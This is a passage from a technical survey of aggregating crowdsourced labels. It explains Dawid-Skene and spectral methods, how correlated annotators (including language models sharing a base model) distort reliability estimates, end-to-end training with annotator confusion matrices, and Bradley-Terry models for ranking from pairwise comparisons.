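If each annotator has a single accuracy, the method extends easily to *K* classes. Two annotators who guess agree 1/*K* of the time. Subtracting 1/*K* from their agreement rate and multiplying by (*K* − 1)/*K* gives (*p*₁ − 1/*K*)(*p*₂ − 1/*K*), and the same division isolates one annotator. When there are many annotators, Zhang and colleagues compare each one with the two others whose agreement is furthest from chance, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero.

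Spectral methods use all the pairs at once. In a square table of average products, each entry off the diagonal is the edge of the row's annotator times the edge of the column's. The table's leading eigenvector, roughly the single pattern that explains most of the table, therefore gives each annotator's edge up to a common scale and sign. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a version that compares items instead of annotators and infers the true labels from the eigenvector. The original version requires every annotator to label every item, but a later one allows missing labels.

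Full confusion matrices are harder to estimate. With two classes and three annotators, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the frequency of one class. Pairwise data give only six numbers: how often each annotator says "fox" and how often each pair says it together. The seventh is how often all three say "fox". Tensor methods use these three-way counts, arranged in a tensor, which is a table with more than two dimensions. They recover the matrices up to a reordering of the classes, which is the many-class form of the reversal problem. The usual remedy is to assume that annotators choose the right label more often than any particular wrong one.

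Three-way counts are scarce in real tables. The standard dataset RTE has 164 annotators, 800 items and ten labels per item. On average, a pair of annotators has fewer than three items in common, and a trio has 0.13. Zhang and colleagues get around this by dividing the annotators into three groups and averaging the answers within each. They estimate one confusion matrix per group from the three-way counts, then estimate each annotator's matrix by comparing that annotator's answers with those of another group.

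*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) compares annotators only in pairs, which requires fewer shared items for the same precision. It makes up for the missing information with an extra assumption. In its simplest form, the assumption is that each class has an expert, someone who almost never gives that class's label to an item of another class. Different classes can have different experts, and the organizer need not know who they are. But everyone else must share items with the experts, so the paper suggests giving every pair of annotators some items in common.

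EM can start from any of these estimates instead of the majority vote, and then improve it. This generally works better than a spectral method alone. On RTE, one spectral method that Zhang and colleagues tested got 49% of the labels wrong, no better than guessing between the two classes. EM got 7% wrong, whether it started from their three-group estimate or from the majority vote.

### What the theorems guarantee

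Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough annotators and items, their starting point followed by one round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. Besides independent errors, the proof needs four conditions:

- Every class occurs, and every annotator labels something.
- Each group's average confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the group answers differently depending on the true label.
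- Within each group, the right label is on average more common than any particular wrong one. Individual annotators may be worse than chance.
- For any two classes, at least some annotators can tell them apart.

The number of annotators required depends on how much information each contributes. With two classes and one accuracy *p* per annotator, the contribution is the edge times the vote weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.08 for an accuracy of 60% and 1.76 for 90%. One annotator with 90% accuracy therefore contributes as much as about 22 with 60%. An annotator who answers only a tenth of the items contributes a tenth as much. If *D* is the average contribution, the theorem requires about 1/*D* annotators, multiplied by terms that grow slowly with the size of the data. With fewer than 1/(4*D*) annotators, no method can avoid getting a fixed share of the items wrong.

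The number of items needed to estimate a full confusion matrix for each annotator grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so going from two classes to ten multiplies it by more than 3,000. If each annotator has a single accuracy instead, the number depends mainly on the third-best annotator. Halving the gap between that annotator's accuracy and chance multiplies the number by at least 64. These are worst-case numbers that suffice for a proof, and EM often does well with far less data, but having many classes or a third-best annotator close to chance does make a dataset harder.

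### Copied answers

Shared errors cause the worst failures. Suppose that annotators A and B work independently and are each right 80% of the time, while C and D both paste the answer of a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. The average products are:

| Pair | Average product |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.36 |
| A or B with C or D | 0.12 |
| C and D | 1 |

Applying the three-annotator formula to A, C and D gives C a squared edge of 0.12 × 1 / 0.12 = 1, or an accuracy of 100%. A's squared edge is 0.12 × 0.12 / 1 = 0.0144, or an accuracy of 56%. The two honest annotators therefore appear barely better than guessing, while the copiers appear perfect. The Dawid-Skene likelihood is also much higher for these estimates than for the true accuracies, because independent annotators with 60% accuracy would hardly ever agree on everything. The final labels are then the chatbot's, which are right 60% of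 the time. If the organizer had kept only the photographs on which A and B agreed, 94% of those labels would have been right.

The formula estimates A's accuracy at 56% when it uses C and D, but at 80% when it uses B and C. This inconsistency proves that some annotators' errors are related, but it doesn't show whose. The same table would arise if C and D were always right and A and B were poor annotators who made the same mistakes.

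Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found both problems in practice. The annotators were 13 language-model setups built on five base models, answering 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Six used the same small Llama model and were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four used Qwen models and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Majority vote got 62.4% of the questions right, and Dawid-Skene got 50.0%. The Dawid-Skene answers matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, and its estimated accuracies had a correlation of −0.62 with the true ones, so it tended to rate less accurate annotators higher. On simulated annotators who erred independently, the same software got 99.2% right and majority vote got 97.8%, so the shared errors caused the failure.

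One way to correct for related annotators is to make each group count as about one vote, which raised accuracy on the MMLU questions to 71.6%. The method used agreement rates to identify which setups shared a base model. But among randomly chosen smaller sets of the same annotators, Berti-Equille found that the correction helped in 98% of those where the largest group was not the most accurate and hurt in 84% of those where it was. Two statistics that might have distinguished these cases without any correct answers did little better than chance when pooled over four benchmarks. An organizer can therefore detect that annotators' errors are related and still not know whether to trust the group.

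### Too few labels, rare classes and coordinated majorities

When annotators have few items in common, chance agreement is hard to distinguish from skill. Two people who guess at random between two classes have a 19% chance of agreeing on at least four of five shared items.

EM can also fail badly when labels are sparse. In their 2019 paper, Ibrahim and colleagues used trained classifiers as annotators and hid about half of their labels at random. On the Nursery dataset, majority vote got 4.8% of the items wrong, but EM starting from that majority vote got 66.5% wrong. On the Adult dataset, the error rose from 16.2% to 75.2%. Both of these EM error rates hardly changed when they hid four fifths of the labels, which suggests that EM had put nearly every item into one class. Starting EM from the pairwise estimate instead gave errors of 4.4% and 16.3%. Sparsity may not be the only cause, because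 EM starting from majority vote did not fail this way on five Mechanical Turk datasets, some of which had a much larger share of missing labels. A detail such as missing smoothing could have contributed. This failure is easy to spot because the estimated class frequencies become absurd, most of the estimated labels differ from the majority vote, and a different starting point gives a different answer.

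Rare classes also make agreement misleading. If 2% of X-rays show a disease, two annotators who always answer "healthy" agree every time, while two careful annotators who are each right 90% of the time on both classes agree on only 82%. A model that estimates one accuracy per annotator will rate the first pair higher. Estimating a full confusion matrix for each annotator avoids this mistake, but the row for the disease is hard to estimate because an annotator who labels 500 X-rays sees only about ten with the disease. It helps to compare the estimated frequency of the rare class with what is known about its frequency, and to fit the model on two random halves of the data. If an annotator's row for that class changes sharply between the halves, the estimate is mostly noise.

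A coordinated majority may be undetectable from the labels alone. Suppose three honest annotators are right 80% of the time, and four others agree in advance to give the wrong answer to every question. The average accuracy of the seven is 34%. If the inferred answers are reversed, the four appear perfect, the three appear right 20% of the time, and the average is 66%. Both solutions fit the labels equally well, and assuming that annotators beat chance on average leads to the false one.

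Outside information about which annotators are connected can help. Berti-Equille took existing answers to ARC, a set of school science questions, and added artificial annotators that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. The accuracy of majority vote fell sharply once they outnumbered the other annotators. Accuracy stayed at about 86% when the newcomers were known to share a base model and were given one vote between them, and at about 72% when the connection had to be inferred from their agreement. A third version looked for annotators who shared wrong answers, as judged by the current estimates of the truth. It got only 46% right, because the newcomers had determined those estimates and so their answers looked correct. Without outside information, an organizer has to use gold questions.

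### Results against majority vote

Zheng, Li and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017) and found that none was consistently best. Ustalov and colleagues later reran several methods on four of those datasets, which are the last four in this table of accuracies. The results for the first five datasets in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who started EM from the majority vote.

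| Dataset | Question for the annotator | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Which of two species is this? | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| TREC | Is this document relevant? | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| Dog | Which of four breeds is this? | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Web | How relevant is this search result? | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| D_Product | Are these the same product? | 89.7% | 94.0% |
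| D_PosSent | Is this message positive? | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| S_Rel | How relevant is this document? | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| S_Adult | How adult is this website? | 76.3% | 74.8% |

Dawid-Skene beats majority vote on eight of the nine datasets, by about 3 to 13 percentage points. The largest gain is on Bird, where all 39 workers labeled every picture, so having many votes doesn't by itself make majority vote reliable. On S_Adult, none of the four alternatives that Ustalov and colleagues tested beat majority vote by more than 0.3 points.

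*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), the newest comparison on human labels, tests item response models against majority vote, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE on six datasets. Item response models come from the study of school tests and assign each annotator an ability and each item a difficulty. They came first on four datasets, but by small margins over the next-best method.

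The room for improvement over majority vote varied by dataset. On CIFAR10H, which has everyday pictures with about 51 labels each, majority vote was already 99.2% accurate. On Dopanim, which has pictures of easily confused animals with about five labels each, it was 80.8% accurate. Dawid-Skene did well on Dopanim, as one would expect when the mistakes follow a pattern and each annotator has labeled about 2,600 pictures. On a set of music clips, majority vote was 69.7% accurate, below the average annotator's 73.3%, which can happen when the less accurate annotators do more of the labeling.

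The study also replaced the labels of up to half of Dopanim's annotators with random ones. The advantage over majority vote grew with the number of random annotators.

Results are less favorable when the annotators are models. Besides the loss on MMLU, Berti-Equille found that Dawid-Skene scored 55.1% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, while majority vote scored 65.0%. The two methods were within a point of each other on ARC and tied at 96.9% on an easy science test.

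### When modeling reliability pays

Modeling reliability helps most when annotators differ widely, err independently and have each labeled enough items, but each item has too few labels for the good annotators to outvote the bad. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 annotators whose accuracy on each of two classes ranged from 30% to 90%. With about 20 labels per item, Dawid-Skene cut the error from 18.9% to 7.7%. With labels from all 100, it cut the error from 1.6% to almost zero, a larger proportional reduction, but one that affected few items.

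Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy helps little when they are about equally good, because the weights are then nearly equal and any differences between them are mostly noise. For this reason, *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority vote with eleven language models, citing earlier studies of groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. Majority vote is a reasonable way to avoid the inverted rankings that Berti-Equille found, but it is also wrong when most of the models make the same mistake.

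Better labels do not always produce a better model. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, classifiers trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than those trained on majority votes, on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For a simpler type of classifier, the difference was under one point. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which used pictures of Indian traffic, models trained on majority votes did better than those trained on labels from STAPLE, a method that estimates reliability much as Dawid-Skene does. The annotators there started from pre-filled labels and changed the class in only about 7% of cases. If several of them left the same wrong label in place, their errors were not independent, which may be why majority voting did better.

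## Training a classifier directly on every annotator's labels

Organizers often collect labels to train a classifier, a program that labels new items. They can first infer one label per item, by majority vote or with the Dawid-Skene model, and then train on those labels as if they were correct. Or they can train on all the raw answers while estimating each annotator's errors, an approach called end-to-end learning. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes the first approach as needing less computation and the second as often more accurate, possibly because it also uses the content of the items. The Dawid-Skene model uses only the annotators' answers, so if a photograph has a single label, the model has no other label for that photograph to compare it with.

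A classifier can compare that photograph with similar ones. Suppose the only person to label a picture is right 70% of the time and calls it a dog. The picture resembles hundreds that other people called foxes, so the classifier puts the probability of a fox at 90%. Combining that probability with the person's label gives odds of 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, in favor of a fox. The classifier also makes it possible to compare two annotators who labeled similar pictures but never the same one. But if it mistakes a rare white fox for a dog, an annotator who labels the fox correctly gets a lower reliability estimate.

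### The classifier's prediction as a prior

In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues built this idea into EM. They wanted to train software to tell malignant from benign spots in medical images. Only a biopsy can confirm whether a spot is malignant, so such software often learns from the opinions of several radiologists instead.

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item starts with the same probability *f*(*k*) of belonging to class *k*. Raykar and colleagues replace it with *p*ᵢ(*k*), the classifier's prediction for item *i*, so the E step becomes

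*q*ᵢ(*k*) = *p*ᵢ(*k*) ∏ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*k*, *x*ᵢⱼ) / ∑ₘ *p*ᵢ(*m*) ∏ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*m*, *x*ᵢⱼ).

The M step updates the confusion matrices by fractional counting, as before, and retrains the classifier with the probabilities *q*ᵢ(*k*) as its targets. The paper uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of image measurements into a probability, but other classifiers also work. If a classifier accepts only definite labels, the organizer can replace an item whose probability of being malignant is 0.8 with ten copies, eight labeled malignant and two labeled benign.

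In one simulation, five radiologists recognized 90%, 80%, 57%, 60% and 55% of the malignant spots, and 95%, 85%, 62%, 65% and 58% of the benign ones. If only the first radiologist calls a spot malignant, that set of answers is 1.4 times as likely for a malignant spot as for a benign one. About 23.5% of the spots were malignant, so the Dawid-Skene formula gives this spot a 0.30 probability of being malignant. If the classifier's estimate replaces the 23.5% as the prior, the probability is 0.77 for an estimate of 0.7 and 0.07 for an estimate of 0.05. In effect, the classifier's estimate acts as an extra label, with more weight the closer it is to 0 or 1.

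Raykar and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a malignant spot gets a higher score than a benign one. In the simulation, estimating the labels and classifier together gave 0.905, against 0.884 for estimating the labels first. On 75 breast lesions labelled by four real radiologists, the joint method gave 0.879, compared with 0.828 for training on majority votes and 0.909 for training on biopsy results. With so few lesions, each of these three figures has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The joint method's estimated labels were barely better than the majority's (0.944 against 0.937), so luck may explain part of the classifier's larger gain.

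### Confusion matrices on top of a neural network

EM is slow with a neural network, because every round involves more training of the network. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, instead adjust the network and the matrices together, in small steps that reduce a single loss. The network predicts the true class, and annotator *j*'s confusion matrix converts this into a prediction of that annotator's answer. The probability of the answer *l* is

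∑ₖ *p*ᵢ(*k*) *c*ⱼ(*k*, *l*).

The loss compares this prediction with the answer that the annotator actually gave. Summed over every answer in the table, it is

*L* = −∑ᵢⱼ log ∑ₖ *p*ᵢ(*k*) *c*ⱼ(*k*, *x*ᵢⱼ).

The annotator from the earlier section labels 45% of foxes and 90% of dogs "dog". If the network gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being a fox and 0.2 of being a dog, the predicted probability that she says "dog" is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. If she says "dog", the loss is −log 0.54, or 0.62. Training on her label as if it were true would give a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61, and would push the network much harder toward "dog". After training, the organizer discards the matrices and uses the network alone.

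This loss differs from the likelihood that Raykar and colleagues maximize because it treats annotators' labels as independent given the picture, rather than given the true label. Suppose a picture is so blurred that the network gives two classes even odds, and two annotators are each right 90% of the time. Under Raykar's model they would agree 82% of the time, because both answers depend on the same true label, but under the network's loss they would agree only half the time. For such pictures, the loss does not use agreement between annotators as evidence of their skill.

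### Why the loss alone is ambiguous

Suppose there are two equally common classes, annotator A is right 80% of the time and annotator B 70%, and every photograph shows its class clearly. Each row of this table then predicts their answers equally well:

| Network's probability for the right class | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
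| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the second row, for example, the predicted probability that A is right is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80. The first row gives the true values. In the next two, the network is less certain than it should be and the annotators appear more accurate than they are. The last row swaps the two classes, as in the three-annotator calculation. All four rows have the same loss, so we cannot distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind.

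A sensible starting point prevents the swap. Tanno and colleagues start with matrices in which every annotator is always right, so the network first learns the classes under their usual names. But this start overrates the annotators, as the third row does. They therefore add a penalty on the diagonal entries of the matrices, which are the estimated accuracies for each class:

*L* + λ ∑ⱼ ∑ₖ *c*ⱼ(*k*, *k*).

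The penalty favors the lowest accuracies that still fit the answers. Among the first three rows, these are the true accuracies. The penalty would favor the swapped solution even more, so the starting point still matters.

Tanno and colleagues prove that the penalty selects the true matrices if two conditions hold. First, the model must reproduce the annotators' behavior exactly. Second, annotators must, on average, give each label more often to items of its own class than to items of any other class, and the estimated matrices must have the same property. When the researchers broke the second condition in simulations, the accuracy of every method they tested dropped steeply.

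They also simulated four annotators, one of them adversarial, for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On average, the labels were right 45% of the time. When all four annotators labeled every picture, a network trained on majority votes reached 52.3% accuracy, EM in Raykar's style reached 70.5% and the penalized network reached 81.2%. Most of the gain came from giving each annotator a matrix, since the network still reached 80.3% without the penalty, although the error in its estimated matrices nearly doubled.

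Minimizing the loss alone can sometimes give the right solution. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, prove this for certain realistic conditions, even when annotators skip many items. The table suggests one simple case, in which A is never wrong. An uncertain network would then make A's answers look less predictable than they are, and A's estimated accuracy could not exceed 1 to compensate, so the swapped solution would be the only remaining alternative.

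### Errors that depend on the item

The matrices so far assume that an annotator is equally likely to confuse foxes with dogs in a sharp close-up and in a blurred night shot. Raykar and colleagues concede that this is "not entirely true", since some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion. Newer methods often keep the assumption. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025), which addresses tasks with few labels, leaves error rates that vary by item to future work.

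*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) adds a second network that estimates *r*ᵢⱼ, the probability that annotator *j* is reliable on item *i*. The model works like MACE with uniform guessing over the classes, except that an annotator's estimated reliability varies with the text, so a doctor's label can count for more on a medical sentence than on a legal one.

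Using a separate confusion matrix for every item and annotator makes the ambiguity worse, because the classifier could label every picture a dog and the matrices could still reproduce all the annotators' answers. Li and colleagues restrict the matrices by treating wrong answers as random guesses, and they first train both networks on majority-vote or Dawid-Skene labels. However, their simulated specialists were each expert in one class, which an ordinary confusion matrix can also represent, so the simulations provide little evidence about skill that varies within a class.

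*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* uses a tighter formula. If the true class is *k*, the log-odds that annotator *j* is right on item *i* are, in the version without a guessing term,

*s*ᵢ(*a*ⱼ + δⱼₖ − *d*ᵢ).

Here *a*ⱼ is the annotator's ability, δⱼₖ adjusts it for the class, *d*ᵢ is the item's difficulty and *s*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong annotators from weak ones. If *s*ᵢ is 1, an annotator with ability 2 and no adjustment is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. Even this model was hard to train together with a classifier. Training was unstable with the estimated pattern of wrong answers, so the researchers spread the probability of error evenly over the wrong classes.

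### Results with real annotators

The same study, from November 2026, also compares both routes on its six datasets. For Dopanim, the set of easily confused animals, 20 laypeople labeled 10,484 photographs from 15 classes. The researchers trained on 9,435 of these, held out the other 1,049 and tested on 4,500 further photographs with known labels. They started from DINOv2, an image network already trained on other pictures, and averaged results over ten training runs.

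Three of the end-to-end methods come from earlier work. Crowd Layer gives each annotator a table of free weights instead of probabilities. CoNAL adds a table of confusions that all annotators share, so it can represent common mistakes. AnnotMix also trains on blends of two items and their labels, which makes a network less likely to memorize errors. The scores are F1 scores, which penalize missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

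| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Crowd Layer | CoNAL | AnnotMix | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 5.0 | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.708 | 0.805 | 0.814 | 0.909 |
| Music clips | 4.2 | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.649 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.714 | 0.697 |
| RTE | 10.0 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
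| CIFAR10H | 51.4 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.837 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR10N | 3.0 | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.933 |

On Dopanim, inferring labels with Dawid-Skene and then training did slightly better than any of the three end-to-end methods. Each annotator had given so many labels that the confusion matrices were easy to estimate without using the photographs. The study's own end-to-end models, which include item difficulty, scored 0.777 to 0.784, below majority vote. Its best result, 0.825, came from estimating the difficulties first and then training the network only on pictures within its current ability.

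AnnotMix beat Dawid-Skene on the other five datasets. Some of its lead may come from blending items, which the majority-vote and Dawid-Skene classifiers did not use. On the film reviews and RTE, even training on the true labels gave no clear advantage, so those two datasets are of little use for comparing ways of handling annotators. On CIFAR10H, several methods beat training on the true labels. One of them used each class's share of the votes as the target and scored 0.909, probably because split votes indicate which pictures are ambiguous.

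Methods with higher F1 scores did not always have good calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Across all six datasets, no method was significantly better than majority vote on both F1 and calibration.

### Tuning without clean labels

That study did not tune its methods. Developers normally choose a method's settings, such as the number of passes through the data or the strength λ of a penalty, by testing on items with true labels. An organizer with only crowd labels has no such items. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) show that tuning can change how methods rank. On a set of news articles, Crowd Layer fell from first at default settings to fifth after tuning with true labels, while another method rose from ninth to first.

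Noisy held-out labels can often replace clean ones for comparing classifiers. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, independently of the item's content. A classifier with accuracy *s* then agrees with them at a rate of 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*. Classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 85% agree with 74% and 71% of the labels, so the better one still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. With 1,000 held-out items, each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a three-point gap is easy to miss. The method fails if the errors follow a pattern in the items, because a classifier that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes then scores higher.

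Herde and colleagues tested several ways of scoring settings on held-out crowd labels:

- Compare the network's prediction with the majority vote, with or without weights for the annotators' estimated accuracy.
- Use the network and the annotator model to predict each person's answer, and count the errors.
- Rank the settings by each of these scores and choose the one with the best average rank.

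Predicting individual answers needs no inferred labels, but like the training loss it cannot detect a model that has swapped two classes.

Herde and colleagues tested 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets with real annotators, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and version. They scored each combination five times, holding out a different fifth of the training data each time. Default settings did consistently badly. Choosing settings by their average rank came close to tuning with clean labels. Choosing them by comparison with the plain majority vote was less reliable but still clearly better than using the defaults.

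The size of the gain varied. On music clips with two labels each, chosen to be wrong where possible, one method's error fell from 59.9% at default settings to 47.4% when the researchers chose settings by average rank. Tuning on clean labels gave the same 47.4%. With one randomly chosen label per clip, CoNAL's error fell only from 40.3% to 37.1%. Training on majority votes ranked last among the 13 methods however the researchers chose the settings.

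## Ranking items from comparisons by uneven judges

Some questions have no convenient list of classes. People find it hard to say whether a text suits the sixth grade or the seventh, but they can usually tell which of two texts is harder. The organizer then has to combine many such comparisons into one ranking. Counting how often each text is judged harder works poorly, because a text compared only with easy texts will often be judged harder even if it isn't hard.

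### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual starting point is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, which here may stand for the difficulty of a text or the apparent age of a face. The probability that an annotator picks *i* over *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *F*(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where *F*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

*F* is the logistic function. Two items with equal rewards each win half the time. An item whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of the time. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model puts A two units above C and predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from people's preferences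 between answers, as the next section explains.

The fitted rewards are those that make the observed choices most probable. With these rewards, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An item that has won every comparison therefore has no finite best reward, because a higher one always fits slightly better. The same happens to a group of items that has never lost to the rest. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) solves this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. These imaginary results work much like the imaginary counts that smooth a confusion matrix, and a setting λ controls their weight.

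### Two ways to describe an unreliable annotator

The plain model treats all annotators alike. Chen and colleagues extend it to Crowd-BT, in which each annotator first forms a preference according to Bradley-Terry and then reports it faithfully with probability *t*, or reports the opposite:

P(*i* over *j*) = *t* *F*(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) + (1 − *t*) *F*(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ).

A spammer has *t* = 0.5, so each answer is equally likely to favor either item, whatever the items are. An adversarial annotator has a *t* near 0, so the model treats each answer as evidence for the opposite preference.

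The other approach multiplies the difference in reward by a number β for each annotator, the rationality parameter:

P(*i* over *j*) = *F*(β(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)).

A β of zero again means that the annotator chooses at random, and a negative β means that the annotator tends to pick the worse item. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive this formula by assuming that the annotator sees each item's reward with random noise added and picks the item that looks better. An annotator with a rationality of 0.5 has twice as much noise as one with a rationality of 1.

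The two models differ most on easy comparisons. This table gives the probability of picking the better item:

| Difference in reward | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, faithful 90% of the time | Rationality 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 92.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.3% |

In Crowd-BT, the error rate never drops below 10%, however obvious the answer, which fits a judge who clicks the wrong button or doesn't look. The rationality model better fits a judge who looks but cannot see small differences, because its error rate approaches zero as the gap between the items grows.

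Choosing the wrong description of an annotator's errors distorts the weights. Suppose an annotator sees well but misclicks on 10 of 100 comparisons with a difference of 5. The best-fitting rationality is 0.44, which predicts 61% accuracy at a difference of 1, but the annotator would actually reach 68.5%. The rationality model therefore undervalues this annotator on hard comparisons. Crowd-BT overvalues a short-sighted annotator on hard comparisons if its data on that annotator come only from easy ones. With enough data, an organizer can tell which description fits by checking whether annotators still make mistakes on pairs that everyone else finds obvious.

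Both descriptions are still used. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with models that give each annotator a separate precision, which has the same role as β.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

In the rationality model, the data depend only on the product β(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), so very different estimates can fit equally well. In this invented example, all four rows predict that annotator A picks Z over Y 88% of the time and that B does so 73% of the time:

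| Solution | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Reward of Z | β of A | β of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shifted | 10 | 11 | 13 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stretched | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reversed | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −0.5 |

The shift and the stretch do not affect the ranking, and a convention can remove them, such as requiring the rewards to have mean zero and root-mean-square 1. Because the zero point and scale are arbitrary, a reward of 2 from one crowd is not comparable with a reward of 2 from another, and a rationality of 1 is not a natural limit of human skill. Crowd-BT also has an arbitrary zero point. Its scale is fixed in principle, but when all the items have similar rewards, only the product of the reward difference and 2*t* − 1 matters, so the data hardly determine the scale.

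The reversal turns the whole ranking upside down. Crowd-BT has it too, with *t* replaced by 1 − *t*. It is the same problem as the swapped classes in the three-annotator calculation, and the usual answer is again to assume that most annotators mean well. Chen and colleagues start with every annotator perfectly faithful. They tested this in a simulation with 100 items and 100 annotators, in which ten annotators compared each of 400 random pairs. The figures are the percentage of item pairs in the right order:

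| Average faithfulness | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.500 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.333 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.166 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

At an average of 0.333, Crowd-BT got 10.9% of the pairs right, so its ranking was nearly the reverse of the correct one. For the last column, Chen and colleagues set each annotator's starting value to their score on five gold pairs, whose order the organizer already knew, and this was enough to correct the direction. The row for 0.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because the direction then depends on whether a particular crowd happens to be right more often than wrong.

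Jin and colleagues probably ran into reversals as well. They simulated nine annotators comparing 20 items and measured success with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In one setting, with three fairly accurate annotators, six poor ones and about 76 answers from each, the rationality model averaged 0.805 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.051. When a third of the annotators were adversarial, including one of the three fairly accurate ones, the average fell to 0.709 and the standard deviation rose to 0.380. Results almost identical to these would occur if 94 runs went as before and six produced reversed rankings.

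### Bias toward a side of the screen or a group of items

Someone who always picks the option on the left is right about half the time if the organizer shuffles the sides. Crowd-BT therefore sets *t* near 0.5 and ignores everything they say. That wastes information if they pick the left only when they are tired or unsure. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues at the search company Yandex propose FactorBT, which adds the bias to the model:

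P(*i* over *j*) = *g* *F*(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) + (1 − *g*) *F*(*bx*).

With probability *g*, the annotator judges the items themselves. Otherwise they react to an irrelevant feature, *x*. If the feature is position, *x* is 1 when item *i* is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. How strongly the annotator reacts is given by *b*. The model can include several such features at once, such as position and the background design of a web page.

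An annotator with *g* = 0.7 and *b* = 2, judging a pair with a difference of 5, picks the better item 96% of the time when it is on the left and 73% when it is on the right. A choice of "right" therefore favors the right-hand item by 18 to 1, while a choice of "left" favors the left-hand item by only 3.6 to 1.

Bugakova and colleagues added simulated annotators who always chose the left item to a set of reading-difficulty comparisons, until there were as many simulated annotators as real ones. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. A second test compared Yandex's results for a search with Google's results for a deliberately spoiled version of the same search, so Yandex's page was better. Half of the added spammers preferred the left and half preferred anything that looked like Yandex. Crowd-BT, which has no term for bias, then looked more stable than FactorBT. Bugakova and colleagues don't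 explain this, but it may be because the spammers who favored Yandex were choosing the right answer, so Crowd-BT gave them high reliability scores and benefited from their votes.

BARP, a model from 2024, deals with bias toward a group of items. If annotator *s* sees every man in a set of photographs as somewhat older than he is, the model adds a number θₛ to the reward of each man before comparing:

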